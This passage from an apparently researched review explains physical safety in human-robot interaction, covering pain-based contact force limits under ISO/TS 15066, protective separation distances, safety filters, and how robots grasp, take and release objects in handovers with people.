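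Behrens and colleagues, working with the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg, then tested 112 people of working age at 28 places on the body. They used an algometer for clamping and a pendulum for blows. The pendulum weighed 6.5 or 16.5 kg and struck the same place repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the participant said it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. For blunt contact, the pendulum struck with a foam pad 30 mm wide.

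The next table compares their proposed limits with those in ISO/TS 15066. The speeds are for the same 11 kg robot, and the clamping speeds assume that the body part cannot move.

| Contact | ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blow to the back of the hand | 280 N (1.36 m/s) | 250 N (1.21 m/s) |
| Clamped back of the hand | 140 N (0.15 m/s) | 150 N (0.17 m/s) |
| Blow to the breastbone | 280 N (0.60 m/s) | 110 N (0.24 m/s) |
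| Clamped breastbone | 140 N (0.27 m/s) | 80 N (0.15 m/s) |

The limits for the hand hold up well, but those for the chest look much too high. The new figure for the breastbone is uncertain because only 20 people were struck there, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (81 to 138 N) is less than half of what the specification permits.

The proposed limits also depend on who works near the robot. Women felt pain at lower forces than men at the breastbone and several other places, and the 110 N figure was calculated for a workforce that is 70% men. For a group of only women, the same statistical model gives roughly 75 N.

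Even a robot that stays within these limits will hurt many people slightly. Behrens and colleagues set the limits at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as ISO/TS 15066 does for its clamping pressures, so three quarters of people have begun to feel pain at the limit. In the model, the median threshold for a blow to the back of the hand is about 190 N, well below the proposed limit of 250 N.

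The Mainz pressures may be too high as well. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test on 11 people with the same kind of plunger, and the Mainz values were on average 2.8 times theirs. The gap was widest at the abdomen, where the Mainz team reported 335 newtons per square centimetre and Behrens and colleagues found 49. They also found the Mainz pressure there hard to reconcile with the Mainz team's reported force of only 36 newtons.

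Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body. Their pain thresholds were on average only about 20% higher than those of the men in the repeat experiment.

Results for impacts also differ between laboratories. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of impacts on 37 people, at two places on the body and from two kinds of surface. The results differed considerably from earlier ones, which the team attributes to different contact conditions. It calls for a method of combining such results before anyone treats the limits as definitive.

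### Pain is not injury

Pain can serve as the limit because it normally starts before injury does. The Fraunhofer tests support this, since none of the 112 participants suffered even slight skin damage. Behrens and colleagues also cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. They therefore ask whether pain limits, which make robots slow, are too cautious, and suggest that future standards might also use the onset of injury.

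It seems too early to give up that margin. Behrens and colleagues know of only one pilot study that has measured the onset of injury in several people. If the threefold ratio holds for the breastbone, bruising would begin at around 330 N, not far above the 280 N that ISO/TS 15066 already permits. For a group of women, it would begin at around 225 N, below the permitted force.

Evidence on severe injury comes from other kinds of research. Zanella and colleagues describe studies that used post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents to estimate how much energy breaks a skull or damages a neck. These studies help show when a blow becomes catastrophic, but they provide little evidence about bruises in living people.

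Sami Haddadin and colleagues studied safety in terms of injury rather than pain. In 2008 they tested a robot's collision detection and reaction on biological tissue, and in 2012 they published "A truly safely moving robot has to know what injury it may cause". Zanella and colleagues cite both papers in support of controlling the energy that passes between robot and person. The harm also depends on what touches the person. A needle can cause sharp pain at an energy that would cause little or no pain from a foam ball.

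The pain experiments also leave out many of the people robots may soon serve. The Fraunhofer participants were between 16 and 67, and doctors excluded anyone with a condition that could cause complications. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men. These samples provide little evidence about children or frail patients who bruise easily. ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, although ISO (2016) says that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

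### Blades and falling robots

A force limit for blunt contact does not protect against a knife, because a thin edge concentrates the force on a tiny area. If 2 centimetres of a blade touch the hand and the edge is 0.05 millimetres wide, the contact area is 0.01 square centimetres, and a permitted force of 140 N produces a pressure of 14,000 newtons per square centimetre. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 170 newtons per square centimetre for clamping the back of the hand, which the blade would exceed at a force of 2 N.

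The pain tests used rounded plungers and pads, so designers can't use them to calculate a safe force or speed for contact with a blade. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but a robot with a smooth arm may still be carrying scissors. Such a robot has to keep the blades away from the person altogether.

Unlike an arm bolted to a bench, a humanoid can also fall on someone. Sárosi lists falls among the hardware problems researchers are trying to handle. Suppose a 60 kg humanoid topples against a standing person's chest at 1 m/s, with its whole mass behind the contact. The reduced mass is 24 kg, and the spring model gives a force of about 775 N, nearly three times the limit for a blow. A fall could easily be faster, since an object in free fall reaches 1 m/s after dropping 5 centimetres.

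If the person ends up on the floor under the robot, its weight alone may exceed the force limit. A 60 kg robot weighs about 590 N, more than four times the 140 N limit for a clamped chest. This is a worst case, because the floor might bear part of the weight and a broad torso would spread the rest. Limiting the force of the motors does not help, because gravity presses the robot down.

### Revisions to the limits

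In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. Zanella and colleagues report that the revised standard adopted the 2016 contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. According to ISO/TS 15066 itself, these limits are based on limited data and may need revision.

A revision is now under way. IFA says the standards committees have received the Fraunhofer results and will take them into account. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, a project on a new ISO 15066-1 about biomechanical thresholds and data began in June 2025.

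Another ISO committee, responsible for machinery in general, has drafted much stricter limits. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) covers contact with any part of an adult's body up to the shoulders:

| Contact | Any frequency | At most once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Blow | 44 N | 120 N |
| Lasting or clamping contact | 22 N | 43 N |

The draft allows a higher risk of slight injury, such as minor bruising, for blows that hit the same person no more than once a day. At 44 N, the 11 kg robot could touch a chest at only 0.09 m/s, compared with 0.60 m/s under ISO/TS 15066. The draft is probably stricter partly because it sets a single limit for all these body parts, which has to suit the most sensitive of them. It does not cover sharp edges or injuries from falls after contact, such as when a robot nudges a patient off balance.

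Voting on the draft closed in September 2025. ISO then referred it back to the committee, and it remains unpublished.

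## How does a robot come close to a person, or take something from a hand, without causing harm?

Force limits matter only if a robot can touch someone while it is moving. Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent such contact by slowing the robot as a person approaches and stopping it before they can touch.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a typical factory arrangement with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when she enters the yellow zone, and stops when she enters the red one.

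### The protective distance

The red zone has to be large enough that the robot stops before the person reaches it. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for this protective distance:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

- *S*ₕ is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and brakes.
- *S*ᵣ is how far the robot travels before it reacts.
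- *S*ₛ is how far it travels while braking.
- *C* is how far a body part can intrude into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*_d and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 made the distance formula binding, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The contact limits are in an informative annex, so they are not binding.

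If the system does not monitor the person's speed, the formula assumes 1.6 metres per second, a walking pace. For example, a robot might move towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, take 0.1 seconds to react and need another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
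| Robot's travel while braking | 0.25 × 0.3 | 0.075 m |
| Total before allowances | | about 0.77 m |

The braking distance is based on the robot's average speed, 0.25 m/s, assuming the robot slows down evenly. Svarny and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that it is slightly less cautious than the specification. Using the full speed throughout would give 0.84 m.

The person's movement makes up more than four fifths of the protective distance, so the robot's stopping time matters more than the distance it covers while stopping. If the robot moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and the protective distance falls to 0.44 m, mostly because the person has less time to walk.

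Published separation distances vary widely. Svarny and colleagues calculated 1.17 m for an arm that moved at 1 m/s and took 0.43 seconds to stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.24 m for an arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowances for the sensor. That figure looks too low because it includes only 5 cm for braking, while an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to zero in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm.

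A robot that must stay 0.77 m from a person cannot hand her an object, because her hand counts as part of her and the robot would have to stop before her fingers got near the object. Slowing the robot almost to a standstill doesn't solve the problem, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.16 m in the 0.1 seconds before the robot reacts.

The rule allows people to touch a robot that is standing still. A robot could hold out a cup, stop, and let the person reach the rest of the way. This may suit a factory worker, but not a patient who cannot lean forward. If the arm has to move within the protective distance, the robot must follow contact limits instead.

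### Switching to contact limits

Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods in one task. A robot arm moved objects while a person periodically reached in to replace one, and a camera tracked the person's head and upper body. The arm moved at up to 1 m/s but slowed to 0.42 m/s when any tracked body part came within 1.33 m, plus an allowance for the size of the body and the arm. The slower speed was below 0.50 m/s, the limit from the contact-force formula for a blow to the chest.

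In the fastest version that used these safeguards, the arm stopped completely only if the person's head came within 0.60 m. The team treated the head differently because it read ISO/TS 15066 as prohibiting any contact between a moving robot and the head. Another version stopped for any body part within that distance and took longer to finish the task.

The reduced speed protects a person's chest if it can move back on impact, but it is nearly three times the spring model's limit of about 0.15 m/s for a trapped hand.

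The method also depends on the camera finding the person. Svarny and colleagues discarded low-confidence detections because these were often false, but such a filter can also discard a real arm. The robot may also block the camera's view of an elbow. The team notes that neither the camera nor the rest of its system was safety-rated, so the experiment demonstrates the method rather than a system ready for a factory.

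*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) includes the perception system's uncertainty in the protective distance, so a robot with a less accurate camera has to stay further away or move more slowly. The method accounts for measurement errors of a known size, but not for a person the camera misses entirely.

### How the arm should move

Inside the protective distance, the way the arm moves affects both whether it hits someone and how hard.

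A motion is legible if someone watching can quickly infer its goal, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup towards two patients sitting side by side. If they know whose cup it is, they will probably expect a direct path. If they don't, the arm can make its goal clearer by swinging early towards the intended patient, though the detour may surprise someone who already knew. Ortenzi and colleagues argue that a collaborative robot's motion has to be legible. Legibility improves safety because the other patient is less likely to reach into the arm's path if she is watching.

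Smoothness also helps. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and people tend to keep it low when they move their arms. The path that minimises jerk over a distance *D* and a time *T* is

*x*(*t*) = *D*(10*s*³ − 15*s*⁴ + 6*s*⁵), where *s* = *t*/*T*

The arm starts and finishes gently, and its speed peaks halfway at 1.875 times the average. Ortenzi and colleagues report that receivers react sooner and adapt faster when a robot moves this way. But a smooth motion can still be too fast. An arm that carries a cup 50 centimetres in 1.5 seconds averages 0.33 m/s but peaks at 0.63 m/s, slightly above the 0.60 m/s limit that ISO/TS 15066 sets for an 11 kg robot hitting a person's chest. Someone who reaches out early may meet the arm near its peak speed.

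The arm's posture also affects how much harm a collision does, because it changes the arm's effective mass. A nearly straight arm that strikes end-on behaves like a very heavy object because its joints cannot easily fold in that direction. Ortenzi and colleagues describe a planner that keeps the arm in low-inertia postures and its centre of mass away from the person, which reduces the harm from collisions that the robot's sensors fail to detect in advance.

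Impedance control makes the arm respond to a push as though a spring and a damper connected it to its planned position. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a person who holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path feels a force of about 20 N. The method needs no camera but relies on accurate control of the arm's motors. In a collision, the arm's mass still produces the first spike of force. If a trapped hand blocks the arm while the planned position keeps moving, the spring force keeps growing, and would reach 100 N when the arm is 50 centimetres from its planned position. A designer therefore has to cap the force or stop the planned position from moving.

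### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each command that the motion-planning software sends to the robot's motors and changes it only if it would break a safety condition. Control barrier functions are one way to write that condition.

The designer first chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a gripper near a hand, *h* could be *d* − *d*₀, where *d* is the distance between them and *d*₀ is the smallest distance allowed. The filter then requires

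d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The closer the gripper is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. The constant *α* sets how cautious the filter is. If *d*₀ is 10 centimetres and *α* is 2 per second, the gripper and hand may approach each other at up to 0.8 m/s when they are 50 centimetres apart, 0.2 m/s at 20 centimetres, and not at all at 10. As long as the condition holds, a robot that starts on the safe side of the boundary stays there. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter usually picks the one closest to the original.

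The guarantee is mathematical, but it depends on what the robot can measure and do. The closing speed includes the person's movement, so if she reaches towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s from 20 centimetres away, the gripper has to retreat at 0.3 m/s, which it cannot do if the arm has no room behind it. If the camera places her hand 10 centimetres further away than it is, the gripper can touch her while the filter still calculates that it is safe. The calculation also leaves out any hand the camera cannot see.

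Ortenzi and colleagues cite a planner that builds safety barrier functions around the links of the arm. In a handover, these functions have to treat the object differently from the gripper, because the person must be able to touch the object. If the robot is holding a knife, the handle may come within the person's reach, but the blade has to count as part of the robot.

### Taking an object from a hand

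To take an object from a person, the robot needs a grasp that leaves her fingers clear.

*Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* describes how to generate training grasps that avoid the person's hand. Software reconstructs a scene of a person holding an object, proposes grasps, and discards any within a safety threshold of the hand. It also starts the gripper on the opposite side of the object from the hand. A model then learns from simulated approaches to a point 30 centimetres from the chosen grasp.

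The software applies the distance check when it creates the training examples. During a real approach, the trained model predicts the next movement from a gripper camera's image and from outlines of the hand and object. It has learned from examples that avoid the hand, but this does not guarantee that it will do the same. *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) uses a similar model that also predicts at each step whether to grasp, so the timing can adapt to the person. With this model, a wrong prediction could make the gripper close too soon, not just in the wrong place.

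Many systems compensate for noisy cameras by drawing an enlarged box around the hand and keeping the gripper out of it. Ortenzi and colleagues call most of these approaches over-conservative. For a small object such as a spoon, the box may cover every part the robot could grasp, so the robot never takes it.

### Following a moving hand

People rarely hold an object perfectly still. Faris, Tadeja and Forni (2025), in *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers*, use simulated springs to pull the gripper towards the object, so the gripper follows when the hand moves. The force of each spring is

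*F* = *F*_max tanh(*kp*/*F*_max)

Here *p* is the distance between the two ends and *k* is the stiffness. When the ends are close together, this behaves like an ordinary spring, but the force never exceeds *F*_max however far away the object is. A simulated repulsive region in front of the hand pushes the gripper away from a direct collision. Because that push is also limited, a strong enough pull from the springs could overcome it.

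The gripper waits 10 centimetres from the object. It moves in only if the person's hand is moving slower than 5 centimetres per second and the gripper is closely lined up with its target. If the hand moves before the grasp is complete, the gripper reopens and backs off. This should protect the person's fingers, though it could drop an object the person has already let go of.

In a study with 16 people, the system succeeded in 98% of handovers, with an average approach time of 4.9 seconds. However, participants wore a headset that tracked their hands, and the software calculated the object's position from the palm and the known dimensions of four objects. In their controlled tests, Faris and colleagues left out runs in which the hand tracking failed or the system lost communication, so those tests do not show what happens to a person's hand when the robot loses track of it. A run ended when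 the gripper closed, so the results do not cover how the robot pulled the object away.

Robots can also follow the person's hand when giving an object. The system in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* generates pictures of hands using the object, picks the one closest to the receiver's actual hand, and keeps adjusting the delivery as that hand moves. Twelve people each received five objects from this system and five from an earlier one. Ten of the 12 thought the new system understood the task better, and handovers that needed no adjustment of the object were 2.67 times as common with it. Ratings of safety and comfort did not differ significantly.

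If a robot is following a person's hand and she pulls it back in alarm, the delivery point moves too, and the robot may follow her unless a separate rule stops it. Zhang and colleagues' simulation benchmark would not reveal this problem because it keeps the receiver's hand fixed during each trial.

### How the robot takes the object away

Once the robot has hold of the object, it can still hurt or startle the person by pulling too soon. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2018), in *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers*, tested this at Disney Research. Twenty-two people aged 22 to 52 handed a 250-gram baton to an arm with an electromagnet in place of fingers. The experiment varied three factors, each with two settings:

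- The arm started either raised, near the place of the handover, or lowered.
- It used either a quick grasp, in which the magnet switched on 1 centimetre from the baton and snapped it in, or a mating grasp, in which the arm first pressed gently against the baton until the surfaces were flush.
- It pulled back at either 10 or 20 centimetres per second.

This 2×2×2 design gives eight combinations. Each person experienced all eight in varying order, with three handovers for each, making 24 in total.

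The arm's maximum pull averaged 5.5 N, or 223% of the baton's weight. Pan and colleagues cite a study of handovers between people in which the receiver's maximum pull was only about 102% of the object's weight. Doubling the retraction speed nearly doubled the force, and the mating grasp produced roughly half as much force as the quick grasp. The starting position had no significant effect on force, but people held the baton more level when the arm started raised.

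Human reaction time explains the effect of speed well, because people need about 150 milliseconds to respond to a touch. At the slow speed, the force peaked after 147 milliseconds, when the arm had moved about 1.5 centimetres. At the fast speed, the force peaked much sooner, before people could respond, and several participants said the robot yanked the baton away. A robot should therefore pull slowly until its sensors show that the person has let go.

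The effect of the grasp is harder to interpret. The mating grasp begins with a push against the person, so the later pull starts from a lower force. When the team measured the change in force instead of its maximum, the two grasps did not differ significantly. Participants found the mating grasp more uncomfortable than a quick grasp followed by a slow pull, even though it produced less force.

Over the 24 trials, the forces fell, and participants rated the robot as warmer and felt less discomfort. Pan and colleagues suggest that people may have come to trust the arm, but they did not measure trust directly, and people may just have learned when the arm would pull. The average force was far below the limits for injury, and a magnet cannot pinch, so the experiment is more informative about comfort and spills than about hurt fingers.

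### When the robot should start reaching

If a robot reaches for an object too early, the person may not be offering it yet, and if it waits too long, she is left holding the object in mid-air. Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025) looked for the best moment to start reaching in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*. They trained a model on 1,200 handovers between people to recognise when someone was about to hand something over. Twenty people aged 18 to 37, nearly all students, then each handed a one-litre bottle to a robot arm 40 times.

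A chime told participants to begin, and the robot arm started moving an average of 2.4, 3.3, 4.2, 5.2 or 6.0 seconds later, depending on the condition. Participants rated whether it started too early or too late. A line fitted to their ratings gave a preferred time of 3.38 seconds.

The 3.38 seconds were measured from the chime, so they include the time a participant took to pick up the bottle and begin holding it out. The arm then needed another 4.62 seconds to reach the handover, for a total of about 8 seconds. Leusmann and colleagues contrast their result with a preferred reaction time of 0.43 to 0.63 seconds when a robot gives an object to a person. Some of that gap is probably because timing began at different points in the studies.

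The robot's timing had little clear effect on the other ratings. Trust and perceived competence varied across the five conditions, but no two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Timing had no significant effect on warmth, discomfort or fluency.

Leusmann and colleagues point out that earlier predictions also bring more false alarms. In their experiment, participants always picked up the bottle to hand it over. At a kitchen table, someone may pick up a bottle to drink from it, and a robot that starts moving on an early prediction then has to stop its arm before it reaches the person's hand.

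## When should the robot let go?

A robot drops the object if it lets go too early. If it lets go too late, the person tugs and is still pulling when the gripper opens, which can spill a mug of coffee.

A robot that lets go too early has little chance of catching the object. Ortenzi and colleagues mention using an optical sensor in the gripper to detect a falling object, but the fingers then have to close before it is out of reach. The robot hand in *Enhancing Object Release Fluency in Robot to Human Handover* (Penzotti and Controzzi, 2025) started moving its fingers about 86 milliseconds after the signal to release. If the fingers took as long to start closing, a dropped object would fall nearly 4 centimetres before they moved.

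### Pull thresholds

The simplest rule is to open the gripper once the person pulls hard enough. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) tried this rule with 68 people who had never physically interacted with the robot. The robot held out an object and asked the person to take it. The gripper opened when the wrist sensor registered a pull of 3 newtons towards the person, or after 10 seconds if the pull never reached that level. A wide base on the gripper kept the object from falling.

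Some participants pulled the object free within three seconds of touching it. Others took longer because they were working out how the robot would release it. Some held on with little or no pull until the 10 seconds ran out, and a few of these told the robot to let go.

During the experiment, 48 of the 68 participants changed how they took objects. Of these, 27 switched between pulling and just holding, so at least 27 failed to pull hard enough at least once. That count includes switches in both directions, so it doesn't show that people learned to pull.

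A lower threshold would have suited these people better, but it would also have let a lighter bump open the gripper. Some designers therefore require two signs before the robot lets go. In their study of the baton recordings, Khanna and colleagues describe a robot that treated an object as shared once the person carried half its weight, but still waited for a pull before releasing it.

### Grip force that follows the load

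Wesley Chan programmed a PR2, a research robot with two arms, to loosen its grip gradually, as people do. Chan based the program on measurements of the forces in handovers between people (*A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, 2012). *A human-inspired object handover controller* (Chan, Parker and colleagues, 2013) describes how the robot adjusts its grip force to the load it measures.

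A simple rule of this kind is

*G* = *G*₀ + *cL*

Here *G* is again the grip force of each fingertip, *L* is the load, and *G*₀ is a small safety margin. To prevent slipping, *c* has to be at least 1/(2*μ*). If the coefficient of friction *μ* is 0.5, a bottle that weighs 5 N needs at least 5 N of grip from each fingertip. Once the person has taken 3 N of the weight, the robot can loosen its grip to 2 N plus the margin. It opens the gripper when the load reaches zero.

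If the person pulls her hand away halfway through the handover, the load returns to the gripper, and the robot can tighten its grip again as long as the gripper reacts quickly enough. A gripper that opens fully at a threshold cannot do this.

Chan and colleagues tested four versions of the controller with users, and report that their design produced human-like handovers that people preferred. Medina and colleagues later compared a controller that continuously adjusts its grip with one that opened the hand fully once the robot carried less than 20% of the load. Continuous adjustment reduced the forces between the robot and the person and shortened the exchange. This evidence is weak, because one person did only four handovers with each controller. The arm also kept moving during the exchange with the continuous controller but stopped with the other, so the grip may not explain the whole difference.

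### Why a touch can look like a grasp

All these rules assume that a person who has hold of the object will pull or lift it in a way that someone merely touching it would not. This assumption can fail. If the robot lowers a bottle onto someone's open palm, the palm pushes up and the load at the robot's wrist falls. A firm grip on the bottle would also resist the downward movement, so the sensor readings could be the same in both cases.

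In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (May 2026), Linfeng Li, Lin Shao and David Hsu have the robot make small probing movements to determine whether a person is gripping a bottle or only touching it. If the robot raises the bottle slightly, the bottle lifts off a palm underneath it, but a hand gripping it pulls down on it. A passive sensor cannot distinguish the two unless the person happens to move in a revealing way.

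Let *u* be the vertical velocity at which the robot tries to move, and *f* the vertical force that the person applies to the object. Both are positive upwards. Apart from sensor noise, the model is

*f* = *w*₊*u* when the robot moves up, and *f* = *w*₋*u* when it moves down

The two slopes, *w*₊ and *w*₋, describe how strongly the person resists movement in each direction. With a firm grasp, both are negative because the hand pushes against the motion. With a touch from below, *w*₋ is negative but *w*₊ is close to zero.

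The robot doesn't know the slopes in advance, so it uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad probability distribution over their possible values and narrows it as measurements arrive. It updates the distribution 200 times a second, using the latest 200 pairs of velocity and force. If the initial distribution treats the slopes as independent, the uncertainty *σ*₊ about the upward slope is given by

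1/*σ*₊² = 1/*σ*₀² + (1/*β*) Σ*u*²

Here *σ*₀ is the initial uncertainty, *β* is the variance of the sensor noise, and the sum covers upward movements only. A robot that has only moved down therefore has no information about the upward slope, no matter how many measurements it has collected.

### The firm-grasp test

The robot releases the object only if the model predicts that the person can produce three target forces. If *L* is the object's weight, these are:

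- 0.5*L*, an upward force of half the weight, as a sign that the person can support the object
- +0.5 N, a small upward force
- −0.5 N, a small downward force

The last two show that the person can resist a disturbance in either direction. Li, Shao and Hsu chose 0.5 N because it is above the sensor's usual noise but small enough for a smooth handover.

The robot lets go only if, for every pair of slopes in the model's 99% confidence region, each target force is achievable at some speed within the robot's limit. Suppose the robot's top speed is 5 centimetres per second and the bottle weighs 5 N. The person must be able to push up with 2.5 N, so the downward slope must be at least 50 newtons per metre per second in magnitude. The upward slope must be at least 10 to give the target downward force of 0.5 N. If the best estimate of the upward slope is 15 but the confidence region extends down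 to 5, the robot keeps holding the bottle and collects more evidence.

To decide how to move next, the robot considers 11 positions within 2 centimetres above or below the gripper. For each, it simulates the next quarter of a second and calculates the information gain, which is how much the movement would reduce its uncertainty about the slopes:

*IG* = ½ ln(|*S*| / |*S*′|)

*S* and *S*′ are the covariance matrices of the slopes before and after the movement, and the bars denote determinants. If the slopes are independent, a movement that halves the uncertainty about the upward slope gains ln 2, or about 0.69, while one that reduces the uncertainty about the downward slope by 10% gains only about 0.11. A robot that has just lowered the bottle will therefore tend to raise it next. The calculation also penalizes distance, which discourages large movements.

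The uncertainty in this model depends on the velocities, not on the forces they produce, so the robot can estimate the gain before it moves. It chooses a new probing movement 10 times a second and checks for a firm grasp 50 times a second.

### A bottle and a toothbrush

Li, Shao and Hsu compared their method with two simpler rules. With the force threshold, the robot releases the object when the person applies more than 1 N in any direction. With the weight threshold, it releases the object when the upward force reaches 80% of the object's weight or 0.5 N, whichever is greater.

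The next table applies the three rules to cases where someone accidentally touches an object from below with a force of 1.2 N. The robot should keep hold of the object in every case.

| Rule | 5 N bottle | 0.3 N toothbrush |
|---|---|---|
| Force threshold | Releases, because 1.2 N is more than 1 N | Releases, for the same reason |
| Weight threshold | Holds, because it requires 4 N | Releases, because it requires only 0.5 N |
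| Active sensing | Holds, because the hand cannot pull down | Holds, for the same reason |

Active sensing may show that the hand can supply both upward target forces, since a palm can push up harder when the robot presses down on it. But the downward target of −0.5 N prevents the release.

Now suppose the person grips the bottle firmly but lifts with only 1.2 N. The robot should let go, but the weight threshold still requires 4 N, so she has to lift harder. The force threshold releases the bottle, although it would have done the same for an accidental touch. Active sensing also releases the bottle, once probing shows that she resists strongly enough in both directions.

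Adjusting grip force to the load would not stop the robot from releasing a toothbrush after an accidental touch. The touch more than cancels the toothbrush's weight, so the measured load falls to zero and the robot opens its gripper.

### The blindfold experiment

Twelve people tested the three methods with 30 kinds of rigid object. Each person wore a blindfold and received ten of the objects, once with each method, so there were 120 handovers per method. Three experts who didn't know which method the robot was using watched the videos and decided by majority whether the person had a firm grasp at the moment of release.

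After ten handovers with each method, participants also rated its workload and usability on standard questionnaires.

| | Active sensing | Force threshold | Weight threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 34.6 | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 63.5 | 67.9 | 56.5 |

Active sensing failed in 3 handovers, the force threshold in 39 and the weight threshold in 42. With the force threshold, the robot often released the object almost as soon as it touched the person's hand. With the weight threshold, the robot dropped light objects too early and held on to heavy ones until some participants gave up. Li, Shao and Hsu count both early and late release as failures, although a robot that holds on to a heavy pan too long is usually less dangerous than one that drops it.

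The low score for the weight threshold doesn't show that Chan's controller would have done as badly. The gripper in the experiment could not adjust its force in real time, so the team replaced gradual loosening with a single threshold. They cite Medina and colleagues as showing that this simplification doesn't lower the success rate, but Medina's comparison measured forces and durations in just eight handovers, so it cannot rule out even a large difference in success.

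Active sensing works only with rigid objects, because a soft object such as a towel can change shape instead of passing the robot's movement on to the hand. The robot also probes only vertically, so it may mistake a hard push against the side of a bottle for a grasp, because friction from the push resists movement both up and down.

The test may also be too strict for some safe ways of taking an object. A person holding a tray on two open palms can support it securely but cannot pull it down, so the robot would probably keep holding it. Detection may also have been easier in the experiment because participants were told to grasp the object and to avoid moving too quickly or forcefully afterwards.

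### Why did the less reliable rule get better ratings?

The force threshold scored best on both workload and usability, even though it failed in almost a third of handovers. Li, Shao and Hsu note that the three methods' scores differ by only about 10 points. They conclude that workload and usability were comparable, and that active sensing balances robustness and user satisfaction well.

The force threshold beat active sensing by 5.7 points for workload and 4.4 for usability, but with 12 participants such gaps could easily be due to chance. Even so, an increase of 30 percentage points in the success rate produced no visible improvement in the ratings, which is surprising if people care about whether a robot drops things.

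One likely reason is speed. The force threshold rarely made anyone wait or tug, while one participant said that active sensing sometimes took too long to check the grasp. Another is that drops probably mattered little to participants, since nobody had to clean up spilled coffee or replace a broken glass. A quick release may therefore have seemed worth an occasional drop.

How long a robot should wait depends on what it is holding. If a drop is *k* times as bad as making the person wait a moment longer, the robot should let go once the probability of a firm grasp exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). For a plush toy, a drop might be no worse than a short wait, so a probability above 50% is enough. If dropping a full mug of hot coffee is 99 times as bad as a short wait, the robot should hold on until the probability exceeds 99%.

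A company that tunes its robot using satisfaction surveys about harmless objects could therefore choose a release rule that is dangerous for hot drinks. Ortenzi and colleagues also cite evidence that deliberately delaying the release has the side effect of making people more likely to follow a robot's suggestions.

### Releasing from a moving arm

In active sensing, the robot adds movements of its own to interpret the forces it measures. Penzotti and Controzzi studied a robot that is already moving when the person takes hold, so it must not mistake the force of its own movement for a touch. For a 0.5 kg bottle accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, that force is 1 N.

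Before the handover, one robot moves the object along a set path to estimate its mass and how that mass is distributed. It uses these estimates to predict the forces its own motion will cause, then subtracts them from the sensor reading. Once the person's hand is within 50 centimetres, the robot starts to let go if any remaining force or twist is more than 50% above the largest one recorded earlier in the approach.

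The experiment also tested whether the robot should release faster when the person reaches faster, as human givers do. Fifteen people took a block weighing less than 100 grams while the arm was still moving. The robot released it at a fixed slow speed, at a fixed fast speed, or at a speed that depended on how quickly the person's hand had accelerated. A motion-capture system tracked the hand.

Penzotti and Controzzi recorded no failed handovers in 180 trials, but participants tended to rate the slow release as late. The adaptive release did not outperform the fast one, so adapting the release as people do may not be worth the extra sensing, though the result might differ for a heavy or fragile object. Participants were told to grasp the block securely, so the experiment does not show what the robot would do after an accidental touch.

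A robot can also take an object's weight into account when releasing it. *Impact of Object Weight in Handovers* (Khanna, Björkman and Smith, 2025) proposes an adaptive release strategy that draws on how people hand over objects of different weights.

### Learning from a second of touch

A robot can also learn from examples when to let go. In *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to give people a box it held in both hands. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model also received the positions of the robot's joints and the forces on eight of its fingertips.

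A force reading from a single moment cannot distinguish a brief tug from the start of a real attempt to take the box. The team therefore compressed the last 0.9 seconds of fingertip forces into 24 numbers and gave these to the model. They compared it with a model that received only the current forces, using ten recordings that included shakes, taps and pushes in the wrong direction. While the robot should have been holding the box, the model with only current forces predicted four false openings longer than 1.5 seconds, and the model with the touch history predicted none.

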